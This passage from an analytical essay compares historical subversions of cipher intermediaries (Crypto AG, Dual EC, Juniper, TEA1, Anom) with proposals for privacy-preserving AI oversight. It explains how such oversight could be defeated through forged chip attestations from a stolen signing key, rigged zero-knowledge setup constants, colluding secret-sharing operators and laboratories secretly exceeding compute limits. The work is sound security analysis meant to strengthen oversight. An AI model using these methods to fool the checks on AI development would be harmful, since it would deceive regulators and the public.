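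The defence could not examine the original court orders or even learn which country had issued them. According to a summary by the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, FAU (2025), the judges accepted this because they saw no sign that the unnamed country had broken the law and because other evidence had confirmed that the chats were authentic. They also rejected the claim that the operation was mass surveillance without suspicion. On 23 September 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court likewise found no constitutional objection to the evidence (BVerfG, *Keine verfassungsrechtlichen Bedenken gegen die Verwertbarkeit von ANOM-Chatdaten als Beweismittel*, 2025).

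Lower courts had not all agreed. A court in Memmingen refused to use Anom chats in 2023, and the prosecutors lost their appeal in January 2025 because they had not presented their complaint properly. An appeal against another court's refusal to hear such evidence succeeded, according to a ruling of 11 February 2026 reproduced by the legal database Omnilex (2026).

The German approach depends on the foreign authorities having been honest with their own court, which is now in doubt. *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat* ("Trust instead of the rule of law"; Althaus and Samek, 2025) discusses reporting by the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung that the FBI and Lithuanian investigators deliberately deceived the Vilnius court to obtain its approval. The paper argues that the German judges replaced effective legal control with trust. If the newspaper is right, this criticism is hard to answer, because a court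 order is a poor safeguard when the judge has been misled and later judges do not examine how the order was obtained.

### The Australian law

In Australia the dispute was about whether the police had "intercepted" the messages, which would have required a different kind of warrant. In December 2022, two defendants, whom the courts call CD and TB, asked to have the evidence excluded. Two courts in South Australia held that there had been no unlawful interception, and on 7 November 2024 the High Court agreed to hear an appeal.

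The government introduced a bill two weeks later, and Parliament passed it on 28 November. The Parliament of Australia's *Surveillance Legislation (Confirmation of Application) Act 2024* (2024) declares that the police obtained the information under a warrant and not by interception. The defendants argued that Parliament had usurped the courts' power, but the High Court of Australia unanimously upheld the Act on 8 October 2025 in *CD v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025).

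Parliament had thus settled the disputed point in the prosecution's favour while the case was under way. Davis (2025) argues in *The High Court of Australia Paves the Way* that the ruling also validates the global "outsourcing" of surveillance, in which one country's police rely on data gathered in another.

Legal approval was therefore weaker in practice than on paper, but it still distinguishes Anom from Crypto AG. The police had to justify their methods to judges, and defendants could contest the evidence at trial, whereas the governments that bought Crypto AG's machines had no such opportunity.

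## What the cases share, and whether the gains justified the harm

The table compares the six main cases. Juniper has its own row because the 2012 intruders took over a design already in use.

| Case | Point of control | Who was witting | What hid it | Who first noticed | Years until official confirmation | Who else exploited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Ownership of the maker | Chief executives and a few specialists | Secret ciphers and nominal owners | Customers, by 1974 | 50 (1970–2020) | Britain, the Netherlands, Switzerland and others; probably Cuba; reportedly the Soviet Union |
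| Dual EC | Constant in a standard | Unknown | Unexplained origin of Q | Certicom's cryptographers, by January 2005 | Unconfirmed after 20 | Nobody known, except through Juniper |
| Juniper | Constant in a product | The intruders; unknown for the 2008 design | Output that looked normal | Juniper, in 2015 | 3 (2012–2015) | The intruders, who replaced Q |
| GEA-1 | Algorithm | Presumably its designers | Secret design | Outside cryptographers, who published in 2021 | 23 until the outside analysis | Nobody known |
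| TEA1 | Algorithm | Designers, ETSI's committee and manufacturers | Non-disclosure agreements | Manufacturers, from the specification | About 26 (1997–2023) | Nobody known |
| Anom | Operation of the service | The FBI and partner police | Copying concealed in the app | The police announced it | Under 3 (2018–2021) | Other police forces, by arrangement |

Skilled people usually found the weakness soon after they could study the design and had a reason to look. Customers spotted a fault in a Crypto AG cipher within four years of the purchase, and Certicom's cryptographers understood Dual EC before NIST adopted it. GEA-1 and TEA1 lasted for decades because few outsiders could see their designs. Juniper fits this pattern less well, because anyone who owned one of its firewalls could have taken the software apart after 2008, but nobody is known to have found the fault until the company announced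 the break-in.

Suspicion alone rarely made buyers leave. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Jordan went on buying Crypto AG machines in large numbers, and RSA kept Dual EC as its default for six years after the public warning. Dover and Aldrich point out that replacing the machines was expensive and that the alternatives might have been no safer. Some buyers feared other eavesdroppers more, and Pakistani officials worried about India rather than the United States. Egypt was an exception and started its own cipher programme with university mathematicians as early as 1975. Bühler's detailed public accusations had more effect than the earlier rumours, and by 1996 countries including Egypt and Indonesia had cancelled or suspended their contracts.

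The cases differ most in who could exploit the weakness and whom it exposed. Exploiting Dual EC requires a secret number, while exploiting GEA-1, TEA1 and Crypto AG's ciphers required only knowledge of the design and enough computing power. Anom's sellers targeted criminals, but Crypto AG sold to more than 120 countries, and Dual EC was available to anyone who followed a US standard, including American federal agencies. Anom had the clearest legal basis, although investigators may have deceived the Lithuanian court that approved it. Swiss law allowed Swiss intelligence to take part in the Crypto AG operation, and ETSI cites export rules for TEA1. No legal authority for weakening Dual EC is public.

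### What the exposed cases leave out

The table includes only subversions that have come to light, so it can't show how common subversion is. Nobody knows how many other cases remain secret or how many intermediaries were honest. The table also makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose agencies weakened ten ciphers in 1996, and five of the flaws take 20 years to emerge and five take 60. In 2026, every known flaw would have taken 20 years to emerge, although the average for all ten is 40. The same bias affects the pattern of early noticing, since a weakness that nobody noticed would not be in the table.

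The known cases may also be unusual in having many participants. According to Dover and Aldrich, American and German veterans of the Crypto AG operation met in Berlin in 1999 and decided to record their achievement. *Minerva*, the history that later leaked, is a summary of a longer secret study. The CIA deliberately gave the summary a low classification so that it could be shared with the BND, whereas an agency working alone would have had no partner to write for.

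Even intelligence services can miss a subversion arranged by their own government. Jacobs reports that the Dutch communications-security authority, at American request, had the electronics company Philips build a rigged cipher machine for Turkey. The authority kept this from Dutch codebreakers for several years, and they could not explain the unfamiliar traffic from Turkey.

Philips was one of several such makers. *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020) names four German companies, besides Siemens, whose encryption business the BND controlled. Jacobs concludes that Western intelligence controlled most of the few firms that sold cipher machines worldwide. Subversion was therefore common in that market, but we can infer little from this about how common it is today, when anyone can build a product on published ciphers.

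Counting every accusation would be the opposite error. Dover and Aldrich heard in interviews that by 1996 the CIA had pressed American computer makers to build in vulnerabilities. They cite only private information, so this could be a hidden case or a rumour.

### How much the intelligence was worth

The CIA history calls the Crypto AG operation "the intelligence coup of the century". Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA in the late 1970s, told the Washington Post (reprinted in the Daily Herald) that he had no qualms about it. Philippe Bauer, a member of the Swiss parliamentary delegation, described the resulting intelligence as a service to the country, according to Swissinfo. Dobson, an intelligence historian, considers the operation ethically unproblematic at first glance. It targeted governments rather than private citizens, and some of those governments, such as Iraq, Iran and Libya,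 sponsored terrorism.

These benefits justify subverting an intermediary only if the intelligence was valuable, nobody but the sponsor could exploit the weakness, and no safer method would have worked.

There is good evidence that Crypto AG produced valuable intelligence. By the early 1980s its machines supplied more than half of what the NSA learned about countries outside Asia and the Soviet bloc, according to Dover and Aldrich. During the Camp David peace talks of 1978, American codebreakers read Egypt's messages to its Arab allies as they were sent. During the Iran hostage crisis they read the messages of Iran and Algeria, which was mediating. Inman said that about 85% of the time, the NSA could answer President Carter's questions about Tehran's thinking.

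The agencies probably claimed too much credit for some other successes. The German history suggests the operation may have decided the Falklands War. Jacobs confirms that Dutch help with Argentina's ciphers was important to Britain, but the Argentines made codebreaking much harder during the war by changing their keys every hour instead of every three days. His Dutch sources also dispute two famous examples. They say the Iranian messages about the 1991 murder of a former prime minister in Paris used a manual cipher, not a Crypto AG machine. They also never saw Libyan traffic from Crypto AG machines, which casts doubt on the claim that the company helped identify the Berlin disco bombers, though they can't rule that out.

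Of the other cases, only Anom has a comparable public record of results, with millions of messages and hundreds of arrests. No intelligence obtained through Dual EC is public.

### Nobody but us

The Crypto AG operation clearly fails the NOBUS test. The CIA history acknowledges that "at least two (and possibly as many as five or six)" foreign countries were reading the customers' messages. The Soviet Union may have been another. Dover and Aldrich cite a German official who included it among the beneficiaries, and a KGB defector who confirmed this to German journalists. During the Lebanon crisis of the 1980s, the KGB reportedly got some of its best intelligence from messages the Greek ambassador sent on a Crypto AG machine. The evidence is thin, but if it is right, weak machines sold to a NATO member helped NATO's main adversary.

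An agency can also rely on superior computing power to keep others out, but this advantage shrinks over time. Philips sold a weakened machine called the Beroflex. Breaking it meant solving up to 2^24 (about 17 million) systems of 150 equations, which was too much for general-purpose computers of the time. Philips designed a special chip that could do it in about 40 minutes, and the Dutch sold the resulting device to the United States and their European partners. An ordinary laptop could now do the same work in minutes. Secret methods also spread. Jacobs notes that a standard attack on shift-register ciphers, already common among intelligence agencies, became public in the late 1980s.

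Dual EC is the best case for NOBUS because exploiting its weakness requires a secret key, and no outsider is known to have found the key for the official points. That protection depends on nobody being able to break 256-bit elliptic curves, which is now in doubt.

The Juniper case revealed another problem. Checkoway and colleagues observe that debate over systems with built-in access had focused on keeping the key safe, but the intruders instead replaced the constant that determines which key works. Their change was tiny, whereas adding the same kind of access to a program without it would usually require far more invasive changes.

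The existing design made the Juniper break-in more valuable, because the new Q allowed silent reading of recorded traffic, while logging in with a master password can leave traces. A defender could reasonably object that anyone who can rewrite a company's source code can plant whatever they like, and that the master password in Juniper's firewalls also went unnoticed for more than two years. The Juniper case also does not prove that intruders captured a working NSA back door, because it isn't publicly known whether anyone held the key to the original Q.

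The NSA may have accepted part of this criticism. Reuters reported a rule requiring some kind of warning if an adversary takes over a back door, and that rule would be unnecessary if only the NSA could ever use the back door. In *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*, Schneier cautions that many claims in the Reuters story are unsubstantiated. He agrees that the agency should keep specific procedures secret, but argues that citizens of a democracy are entitled to know the general rules.

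### Whether there was a safer way

The NSA once doubted that buying Crypto AG was necessary. Dobson recounts that in the late 1960s its leaders thought most of Hagelin's customers were too unsophisticated to protect their messages, whatever machines they used. Turkey's experience supports this view. Turkey used French machines with punched tapes that give perfect secrecy if each tape is used only once, but its operators reused them repeatedly, so foreign codebreakers could read the messages without anyone rigging the machines.

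But such mistakes don't last forever. Turkey eventually looked for new equipment, and the United States wanted to make sure Turkey got a machine whose messages American codebreakers could read. The agencies themselves also estimated that Crypto AG accounted for a large share of what they could read. Less deceptive methods existed during the Cold War, but they would probably have produced much less intelligence.

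For Dual EC, the claim that no safer method existed is much weaker. The NSA could have attacked the equipment of particular targets without weakening a standard for everyone. Anom was also a deception, but a much narrower one. ETSI could have met export limits openly, as it now does by publishing TEA7's reduced strength. Buyers tend to avoid weaknesses they know about, as the Clipper chip showed, so secrecy gave the agencies some access they would otherwise have lost. The hidden weaknesses were still unsafe for everyone else.

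### Allies, bystanders and trust

Dover and Aldrich argue that the operation mainly exploited poorer countries. Governments paid millions for the machines and, by their estimate, billions more for the clerks and secure rooms needed to use them, while a small group of richer countries read the messages. They compare this to extracting raw materials. They also describe how Britain and the United States supplied cipher machines to NATO allies at heavily subsidised prices, partly to discourage them from building their own industries. The subsidies improved the allies' security against the Soviet Union but left them more dependent on the countries that were spying on some of them.

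Not all the customers were innocent victims. Argentina wanted to spy on its neighbours, so it asked Crypto AG not to tell them about a flaw. This weakens the objection that the operation deceived governments, but not the objection that it harmed other people.

In the late 1970s, South American dictatorships coordinated kidnappings and killings in a campaign called Operation Condor. *Thailand among countries targeted in CIA-Crypto espionage* (Miller and Mueller, 2020) reports that the dictatorships set up a secret network using Crypto AG machines. US ambassadors were told to express concern about planned assassinations, but a 1976 memo shows that the CIA focused largely on avoiding political blame. The documents show no substantial effort by US officials to expose or stop the abuses.

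John Sifton of Human Rights Watch said knowledge of atrocities always creates a moral obligation, and in extreme cases a legal one. Former intelligence officials called this standard unrealistic. One recalled that during the Second World War the Allies sometimes let German attacks go ahead to avoid revealing that they could read German messages.

That comparison assumes that acting on the intelligence would have destroyed the source. In 1986 Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages, and the agencies feared for the Crypto AG operation, but governments kept buying the machines. The danger may have been smaller than officials believed. The Washington Post traced Iran's later suspicions of Crypto AG to Reagan's remarks, while Dover and Aldrich write that Iran did not pick up on the remarks. How much the United States could have done also depends on what the Condor messages revealed and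 when, which isn't public.

Bühler's treatment is harder to defend. Governments expect others to spy on them, but Crypto AG's sales staff had never agreed to the risks of working for a spying operation. After Bühler came home, CIA officials endorsed a plan to have the company's lawyers sue him and prolong the case until he was exhausted. Miller and Mueller report that he settled, falsely declared his accusations baseless, and faced a penalty of 100,000 Swiss francs each time he spoke to the press.

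Very few people were in a position to object. Within the US State Department, only the secretary of state was cleared to know how the operation worked, according to Dover and Aldrich. Dobson notes that German intelligence chiefs repeatedly expressed moral qualms but continued anyway.

The loss of trust is hard to measure. Balthasar Glättli, a Swiss Green politician, called his country's conduct "banana republic behaviour", while the Swiss government saw no damage to its credibility. Many customers stayed with Crypto AG despite their suspicions, but they often had no clearly safer supplier, so the fact that they stayed doesn't show that the deception was harmless.

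A subverted standard can do wider harm, because people with no connection to any intelligence target rely on it. Crypto AG's owners gained a great deal of intelligence, and the harm fell mostly on foreign governments. If the NSA did plant a back door in Dual EC, it also put American agencies and companies at risk, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the benefits.

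## Whom privacy-preserving AI oversight would have to trust

Privacy-preserving oversight means checking that someone follows a rule without seeing the secrets involved. Several proposals would supervise AI developers this way, using special chips, mathematical proofs or jointly guarded buildings. All of them would create new security intermediaries, which a third party could try to subvert as the CIA and the BND subverted Crypto AG.

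### What the checks are for

A regulator might want to know whether the model a company offers the public is the one that passed a safety test, or whether its training data included instructions for making weapons. Rival states might want to know much more. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. Developers might have to report AI systems during and after training, use only approved systems, and keep them from helping with fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya doubts that inspectors could check these rules from totals such as the computing power used in training, and wants evidence about each job the chips run.

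That evidence contains many secrets. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to develop it. Training data and methods are trade secrets, users' messages are private, and armies use AI for work they will not show a rival. The inspector also has secrets, such as test questions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and that a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

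Human inspectors remember what they see, but two parties can read a program in advance and confirm that it reports only an agreed result. Harack describes a trial in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the non-profit organisation OpenMined did this with private data from more than one organisation. He thinks the method is ready for commercial models but would not rely on it to keep secrets from a determined great power. Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful about the longer term, concluding in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify compliance with rules about AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

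### Leaks and false certificates

An oversight tool can leak secrets to whoever controls it, as Crypto AG's machines did, and such a leak harms the laboratory and its users. The tool can also certify something false, for example that a laboratory ran an approved program when it ran a different one. This harms the regulator and everyone the rule protects. Juniper's ScreenOS was falsely certified by accident when it passed validation as a product that used the X9.31 generator, which never ran.

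| Means of checking | Whom both sides must trust | How secrets could leak | How a false result could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that report what they run | The chip maker | A fake chip receives data meant for a real one | A forged report names the approved program |
| Mathematical proofs | The authors of the code and constants | The program hides secrets in the proof | Someone who knows the number behind the constants forges a proof |
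| Joint computation on divided data | The operators | The operators pool their pieces | An operator alters a piece |
| A mutually trusted data centre | The builders, guards and suppliers | Hidden equipment transmits data | Altered hardware gives the wrong answer |
| Evaluators inside the laboratory | The evaluators and their employer | Someone recruits or hacks them | The laboratory deceives them |

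### A copied signing key

The proposals closest to practical use rely on trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor like the one where Motorola's radio kept its ciphers. The chip proves what it is running by issuing an attestation, a signed statement that others can check against a key the maker controls.

Suppose a regulator requires a laboratory to run every public request through an approved model and safety filter. They agree on a program that does this and calculate its fingerprint, a short number that would change if anyone altered the program. The check then works like this:

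1. The regulator sends the laboratory's chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip calculates the fingerprint of the program it has loaded.
3. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with its own private key.
4. It attaches a certificate, signed with the chip maker's key, confirming that this private key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The regulator checks both signatures, the random number and the fingerprint.

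The regulator learns which program is running but sees none of the users' messages. The random number stops the laboratory from sending an old report.

A third party who copied the chip maker's signing key, perhaps by bribing an employee or breaking into the company, could create a new private key on an ordinary computer and sign a certificate saying that the new key belongs to a genuine chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that whoever can certify a key in this way can produce valid reports about any program without having a chip.

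The third party could use this power to help the laboratory cheat. The laboratory runs an unapproved model with no filter, and the third party answers the regulator with the approved fingerprint and the right random number, so every check succeeds. The chip maker may not know, because copying a key leaves the original in place.

A third party that can forge attestations could also steal the laboratory's weights. Suppose the laboratory has to send its weights to a sealed chip at a test centre. It first asks for an attestation, which includes a public key for encrypting the weights. If the third party controls the connection, it can reply with a forged attestation containing its own public key. The laboratory then encrypts the weights with that key, so the third party can decrypt them, keep a copy and pass them on to the real chip so that the test runs normally.

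This theft is harder to exploit than the Dual EC backdoor. Someone who knows *d* can decrypt a recording made years earlier, but a copied signing key only lets its holder impersonate a chip. The third party therefore has to interfere with the connection while it is live, which gives the victim some chance of noticing. Sabotaging the chip's random-number generator could let the third party read the traffic without interfering.

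An attacker does not always need the maker's key. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by tapping the connection between processor and memory. Gloria Z considers this kind of attack relatively easy for a state that owns the machines.

A genuine report can also mislead, because many programs change their behaviour according to settings they read at startup, and the fingerprint may not cover those settings. A laboratory could exploit such a gap without stealing anything. Gloria Z recounts that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this risk in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. She thinks such gaps may be the most likely way for these systems to fail.

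### One key-holder and many laboratories

A copied key becomes far more valuable when many laboratories use the same maker's chips. Suppose ten of them agree to limit each training run to 10^24 calculations, a threshold that Gloria Z takes from a treaty MIRI has proposed. She calculates that a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 calculations a second, could reach this limit in about 100 days using 1% of its capacity. With forged reports for every chip, a cheating laboratory could use the whole data centre and reach the limit in about 28 hours, while the other nine kept to it because they believed the tenth did too.

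The key-holder could choose which laboratory to help. It could also intercept the other laboratories' weights and secret tests, or frame one of them with a signed report that one of its chips had run a forbidden program. Crypto AG's owners could read their customers' messages but could not decide which government appeared to be keeping its promises.

The key-holder would have reason to save forgery for the most valuable occasions. A forged report might conflict with other evidence, such as a data centre's electricity use, and exposing one forgery would cast doubt on every certificate signed with the same key. Intelligence agencies similarly hesitate to act on intercepted messages when doing so might reveal their source.

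Some proposals would give an intermediary even more power by making chips work only while they have a current licence. Harack and colleagues warn that if the inspecting side issues the licences, it might gain arbitrary political control over the other side's hardware. They suggest states might accept this if each had the same control over the other, as in nuclear deterrence. But a third party that secretly controlled the licences could switch off both sides' chips.

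### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chips

China has already accused an American chip maker of having such a switch. Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, to comply with US export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks", as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

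The regulator feared that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, its statement relies on US lawmakers' calls for location tracking and on unnamed American AI experts, who supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. It doesn't describe any back door found in an H20. Two members of Congress had in fact introduced a bill in May 2025 to require advanced chips to include "security mechanisms" that would detect smuggling, but it had not progressed by the time of the summons.

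Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors giving anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then published a longer denial, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls built-in shutdown controls "single points of failure" and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper chip as a warning. Reber is a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

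The denial did not settle the matter in China:

- In August 2025 the authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, above all for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).
- By early November they had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters story, adds that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips. Most Chinese data centres have had state support, Business Standard notes, so the order had a wide reach.
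- In July 2026 officials planned to let leading AI companies buy limited numbers of the more powerful H200, possibly fewer than 200,000 in all, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).
- In November 2026 hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting unused in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in, as CNews reported in *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны* (2026) ("Paradoxes of the world chip war").

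China's conduct is weak evidence that the H20 had a back door, because the government had other reasons to keep the chip out. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the partial opening of July 2026 as temporary relief for companies short of chips, while Beijing still aimed for self-sufficiency. Even a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026).

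Nvidia's denial is also weak evidence, since Crypto AG denied everything too. But an honest company would also have found it hard to prove its innocence. Harack and colleagues know of no way to examine an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying it. China could take some H20s apart, but it would learn little about the rest, because nobody can prove that two such chips are identical.

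Nvidia denied that anyone could control or read its chips remotely. Even if that is completely true, the chips would not be safe for oversight, because someone with Nvidia's signing key could forge reports without touching a chip. The dispute also shows a political problem for chip-based oversight, because some proposals would enforce an agreement with the same location checks that the Chinese regulator called a threat.

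### The number behind a proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A laboratory could use one to show that an answer came from an approved model while keeping the weights secret. The regulator could check the proof without having to trust the laboratory's chips. According to Gloria Z, such proofs still slow AI models down by several orders of magnitude, and Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they improve.

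Some of these proofs depend on constants that resemble P and Q in Dual EC. The laboratory encodes its computation as a polynomial *f*(*x*), and then proves that *f* has certain values at certain points. Take *f*(*x*) = *x*² + 1 and the true statement that *f*(3) = 10. Because it is true, *f*(*x*) − 10 can be divided by *x* − 3 with nothing left over:

*x*² − 9 = (*x* − 3)(*x* + 3).

The laboratory uses the quotient, *x* + 3, as its proof. To avoid revealing whole polynomials, the regulator checks the equation at one secret point, *t*. If *t* is 5, the left side is 26 − 10 = 16. The quotient is 8 and *t* − 3 is 2, so the right side is also 16, and the proof passes.

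A laboratory that knew *t* could prove a false claim, such as *f*(3) = 12. The left side would be 26 − 12 = 14, so the laboratory would pass by submitting a quotient of 7, because 7 × 2 = 14. Without knowing *t*, it would have no practical way to find that quotient.

Real systems hide *t* by publishing multiples of a point on an elliptic curve: G, *t*G, *t*²G and so on. These constants let both sides do the calculations without learning *t*. Whoever made them is therefore in the same position as whoever chose Q, and outsiders cannot tell whether that person deleted *t*. Having many people choose *t* together reduces this risk, and some newer proof systems have no such secret.

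Someone who knows *t* can forge proofs but usually can't use it to read what an honest laboratory has hidden. Most zero-knowledge proofs use random numbers to mask the secrets, but rigged software could choose those numbers so that an attacker can recover the secrets from the proof, as in kleptography. The software could also contain a flaw, deliberate or accidental, that makes it accept false statements.

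### Operators who promise not to collude

In a joint computation, several operators each receive a piece of the data that means nothing by itself. Suppose two laboratories tell a regulator how much computing power they use in total, but neither wants to reveal its own figure. Laboratory A uses 42 units and Laboratory B uses 31. Each splits its figure into three numbers that look random but add up to the right last two digits. Each operator adds the two numbers it receives and keeps the last two digits:

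| | Operator 1 | Operator 2 | Operator 3 | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 17 | 58 | 67 | 42 |
| Laboratory B | 90 | 5 | 36 | 31 |
| Operator's total | 7 | 63 | 3 | 73 |

The regulator adds the operators' totals and gets 73, the correct answer. Two operators who share their data still learn nothing about either laboratory's figure, but all three together can recover both. In this simple version, producing a false result is easier than leaking the figures because it takes only one dishonest operator instead of three. If Operator 1 reports 2 instead of 7, the regulator gets 68 and cannot detect the error. More elaborate versions can detect the change but require more computing.

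The protection against leaks also depends on the operators being independent. The history of cipher machines gives reason to doubt that they would be, since Western intelligence services controlled most of the few firms that sold the machines. A government that compared two suppliers might have been comparing two firms controlled by the same alliance. Three operators in three countries could likewise have the same hidden owner, or could all run software from one company.

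### A data centre that both sides build

Harack and colleagues propose that rival states build and guard a data centre together, perhaps in a neutral country. Each state would keep running AI in its own facilities, where special hardware would record fingerprints of the programs and data. The state would later bring some of the data to the shared building, where computers would confirm that it matched the fingerprints, test whether it followed the rules and release only the result. Each side might keep the right to erase or destroy the computers if someone attacked the building to get at the data.

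The builders and guards of a neutral data centre would have great power over it, but each side would watch the other's. That makes a secret owner, as the CIA was of Crypto AG, much less likely. Mutual watching protects the two states from each other better than from a shared supplier, since both would probably fill the building with advanced chips that neither could inspect. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution, and they call the feasibility of neutral data centres a major crux for AI verification.

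Cankaya is more pessimistic about shared chips and recommends giving up on them. One reason is an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

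In Cankaya's design, each side therefore uses and trusts only its own computers. Devices on the data centre's network cables would send the inspecting side fingerprints of the traffic, while the data stayed with its owner. The inspecting side would later pick fingerprints at random, and the owner would have to enter the matching data into a sealed room inside its own facility. There, both sides' computers would rerun the work and compare their conclusions before releasing anything. The only parts that both sides would have to trust are simple ones, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one fibre into two.

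This removes the chip maker as a shared point of failure but still requires trust in the guards and inspectors who would have to keep anyone from bypassing the cables or replacing the devices. Cankaya therefore suggests teams with varied backgrounds who watch one another. A small leak would also remain, because an inspector's computer could be programmed to block a result by disagreeing, and each agreement or disagreement could pass on one bit of secret information. The two sides would have to limit how many such failures they tolerated.

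### Evaluators inside the laboratories

People can also be the intermediaries. Harack notes that AI companies generally let outside evaluators question a model and read its answers, but not examine its training data, algorithms or weights. Evaluators working inside a laboratory could see more, within limits they would have to negotiate. Such limits can be detailed in arms control. According to Harack and colleagues, the rules for verifying the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty filled 500 pages, and nuclear inspection rules can let inspectors weigh or measure an object without seeing it directly.

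If the laboratory can redact the evaluators' reports, the public would have to trust both the evaluators and the laboratory. A redaction may protect a trade secret or hide an embarrassing fact, and an outside reader can't tell which. The evaluators have seen the missing passage, so they at least know whether the laboratory was fair in removing it.

Evaluators with this access could notice problems that attestation would miss. A signed report can confirm that a laboratory's safety filter is running, but someone still has to check which of its work the filter covers.

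Human evaluators may learn more than their task requires, which is the problem privacy-preserving tools are meant to solve. Harack and colleagues note that this worried both sides in Cold War arms control, and suggest, as an extreme measure, that assessors who see a state's most sensitive data could live apart from most of society for a time. They also doubt that a high-stakes agreement could depend on human evaluators alone, partly because a state could keep them away from anyone who had seen a violation.

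If one organisation placed evaluators in several laboratories, an intelligence service that recruited or hacked its staff might get secrets from every laboratory. But people can also object, resign or talk to the press, and Crypto AG's managers had constant trouble with engineers who improved its ciphers. A rigged chip, by contrast, will keep signing false reports until someone discovers the tampering.

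### How far the comparison holds

The parties to AI oversight would be better placed to detect subversion than most of Crypto AG's customers were. The few leading laboratories employ people who can read code and test hardware, and the states that matter most have their own codebreakers and chip engineers. The Swiss army could inspect its Crypto AG machines and knew what to look for, and as far as Swiss investigators could tell, it received no weak ones. Both sides would also read an oversight program before running it, whereas Crypto AG's customers could not study its secret ciphers.

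Rival states would also expect each other to cheat, whereas Crypto AG's customers bought from a supposedly neutral company. Cankaya argues that this favours the inspectors, because a secret cheater has to escape detection every time. If inspectors checked one job in every thousand, a laboratory that ran 1,000 forbidden jobs would have about a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that ran 5,000 would have less than a 1% chance. These odds hold only if the sampling is fair and the check is sound. If a forged attestation could pass the check, repeating the check would not make detection more likely.

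Expertise has not always been enough either. The committee that standardised Dual EC included people who understood the attack, but it kept the official points, partly because a manufacturer had already built a product with them. AI oversight would face the same pressure on a larger scale, because states are unlikely to replace millions of chips over a theoretical weakness. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.8 million data-centre chips in 2023, according to an estimate that Harack and colleagues cite. Gloria Z also expects complacency, such as failing to install updates and using signature checks that don't verify anything.

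The small number of suppliers is perhaps the closest parallel with Crypto AG. TSMC, in Taiwan, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines needed to produce them. A few American firms, such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, hold the keys that certify trusted execution environments. A Chinese laboratory would have as much reason to worry about these firms as Egypt had to worry about Crypto AG. Gloria Z sees some progress in chip designs that anyone can inspect, several of which are already in commercial products, but publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

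Another danger doesn't depend on secret subversion. Gloria Z, who supports trusted execution environments, fears that governments will present mass surveillance as a "freedom tax" required for safe AI. She hopes that sealed chips can prevent this by enforcing rules without showing anyone the messages, and suggests that outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't using AI to spy on its citizens.

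A system that can check messages for one purpose can check them for others. Cankaya wants evidence detailed enough to test almost any rule, stored so that inspectors can re-examine it with newer software. This makes cheating harder and allows an agreement to adapt, but it also means a system built to find users seeking help with weapons could be switched to finding political dissent without new hardware. The state under inspection could refuse a change that exposed its own secrets, but it might welcome one that told it more about its citizens. The users whose messages were searched would have no veto.

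## Technical safeguards tested against the cases

Cryptographers have several technical ways to make an intermediary's work easier to check. Each would have stopped or exposed at least one of the six subversions, but none would have worked against all six.

### Open competitions

The best-known open competition in cryptography produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that replaced DES. In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to submit a design. The next year it accepted 15 entries, published them and asked everyone, including the competitors, to attack them. Six cryptographers found a serious weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. One of them, Niels Ferguson, later reported the attack on Dual EC. In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

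A cipher competition gives each design to rival cryptographers, who gain by finding faults in it. That would almost certainly have stopped TEA1, because anyone who reads the specification can see that the key is cut from 80 bits to 32. GEA-1's flaw is subtler, but outside cryptographers found it once they had the design. An agency could still enter a cipher that only it knows how to attack.

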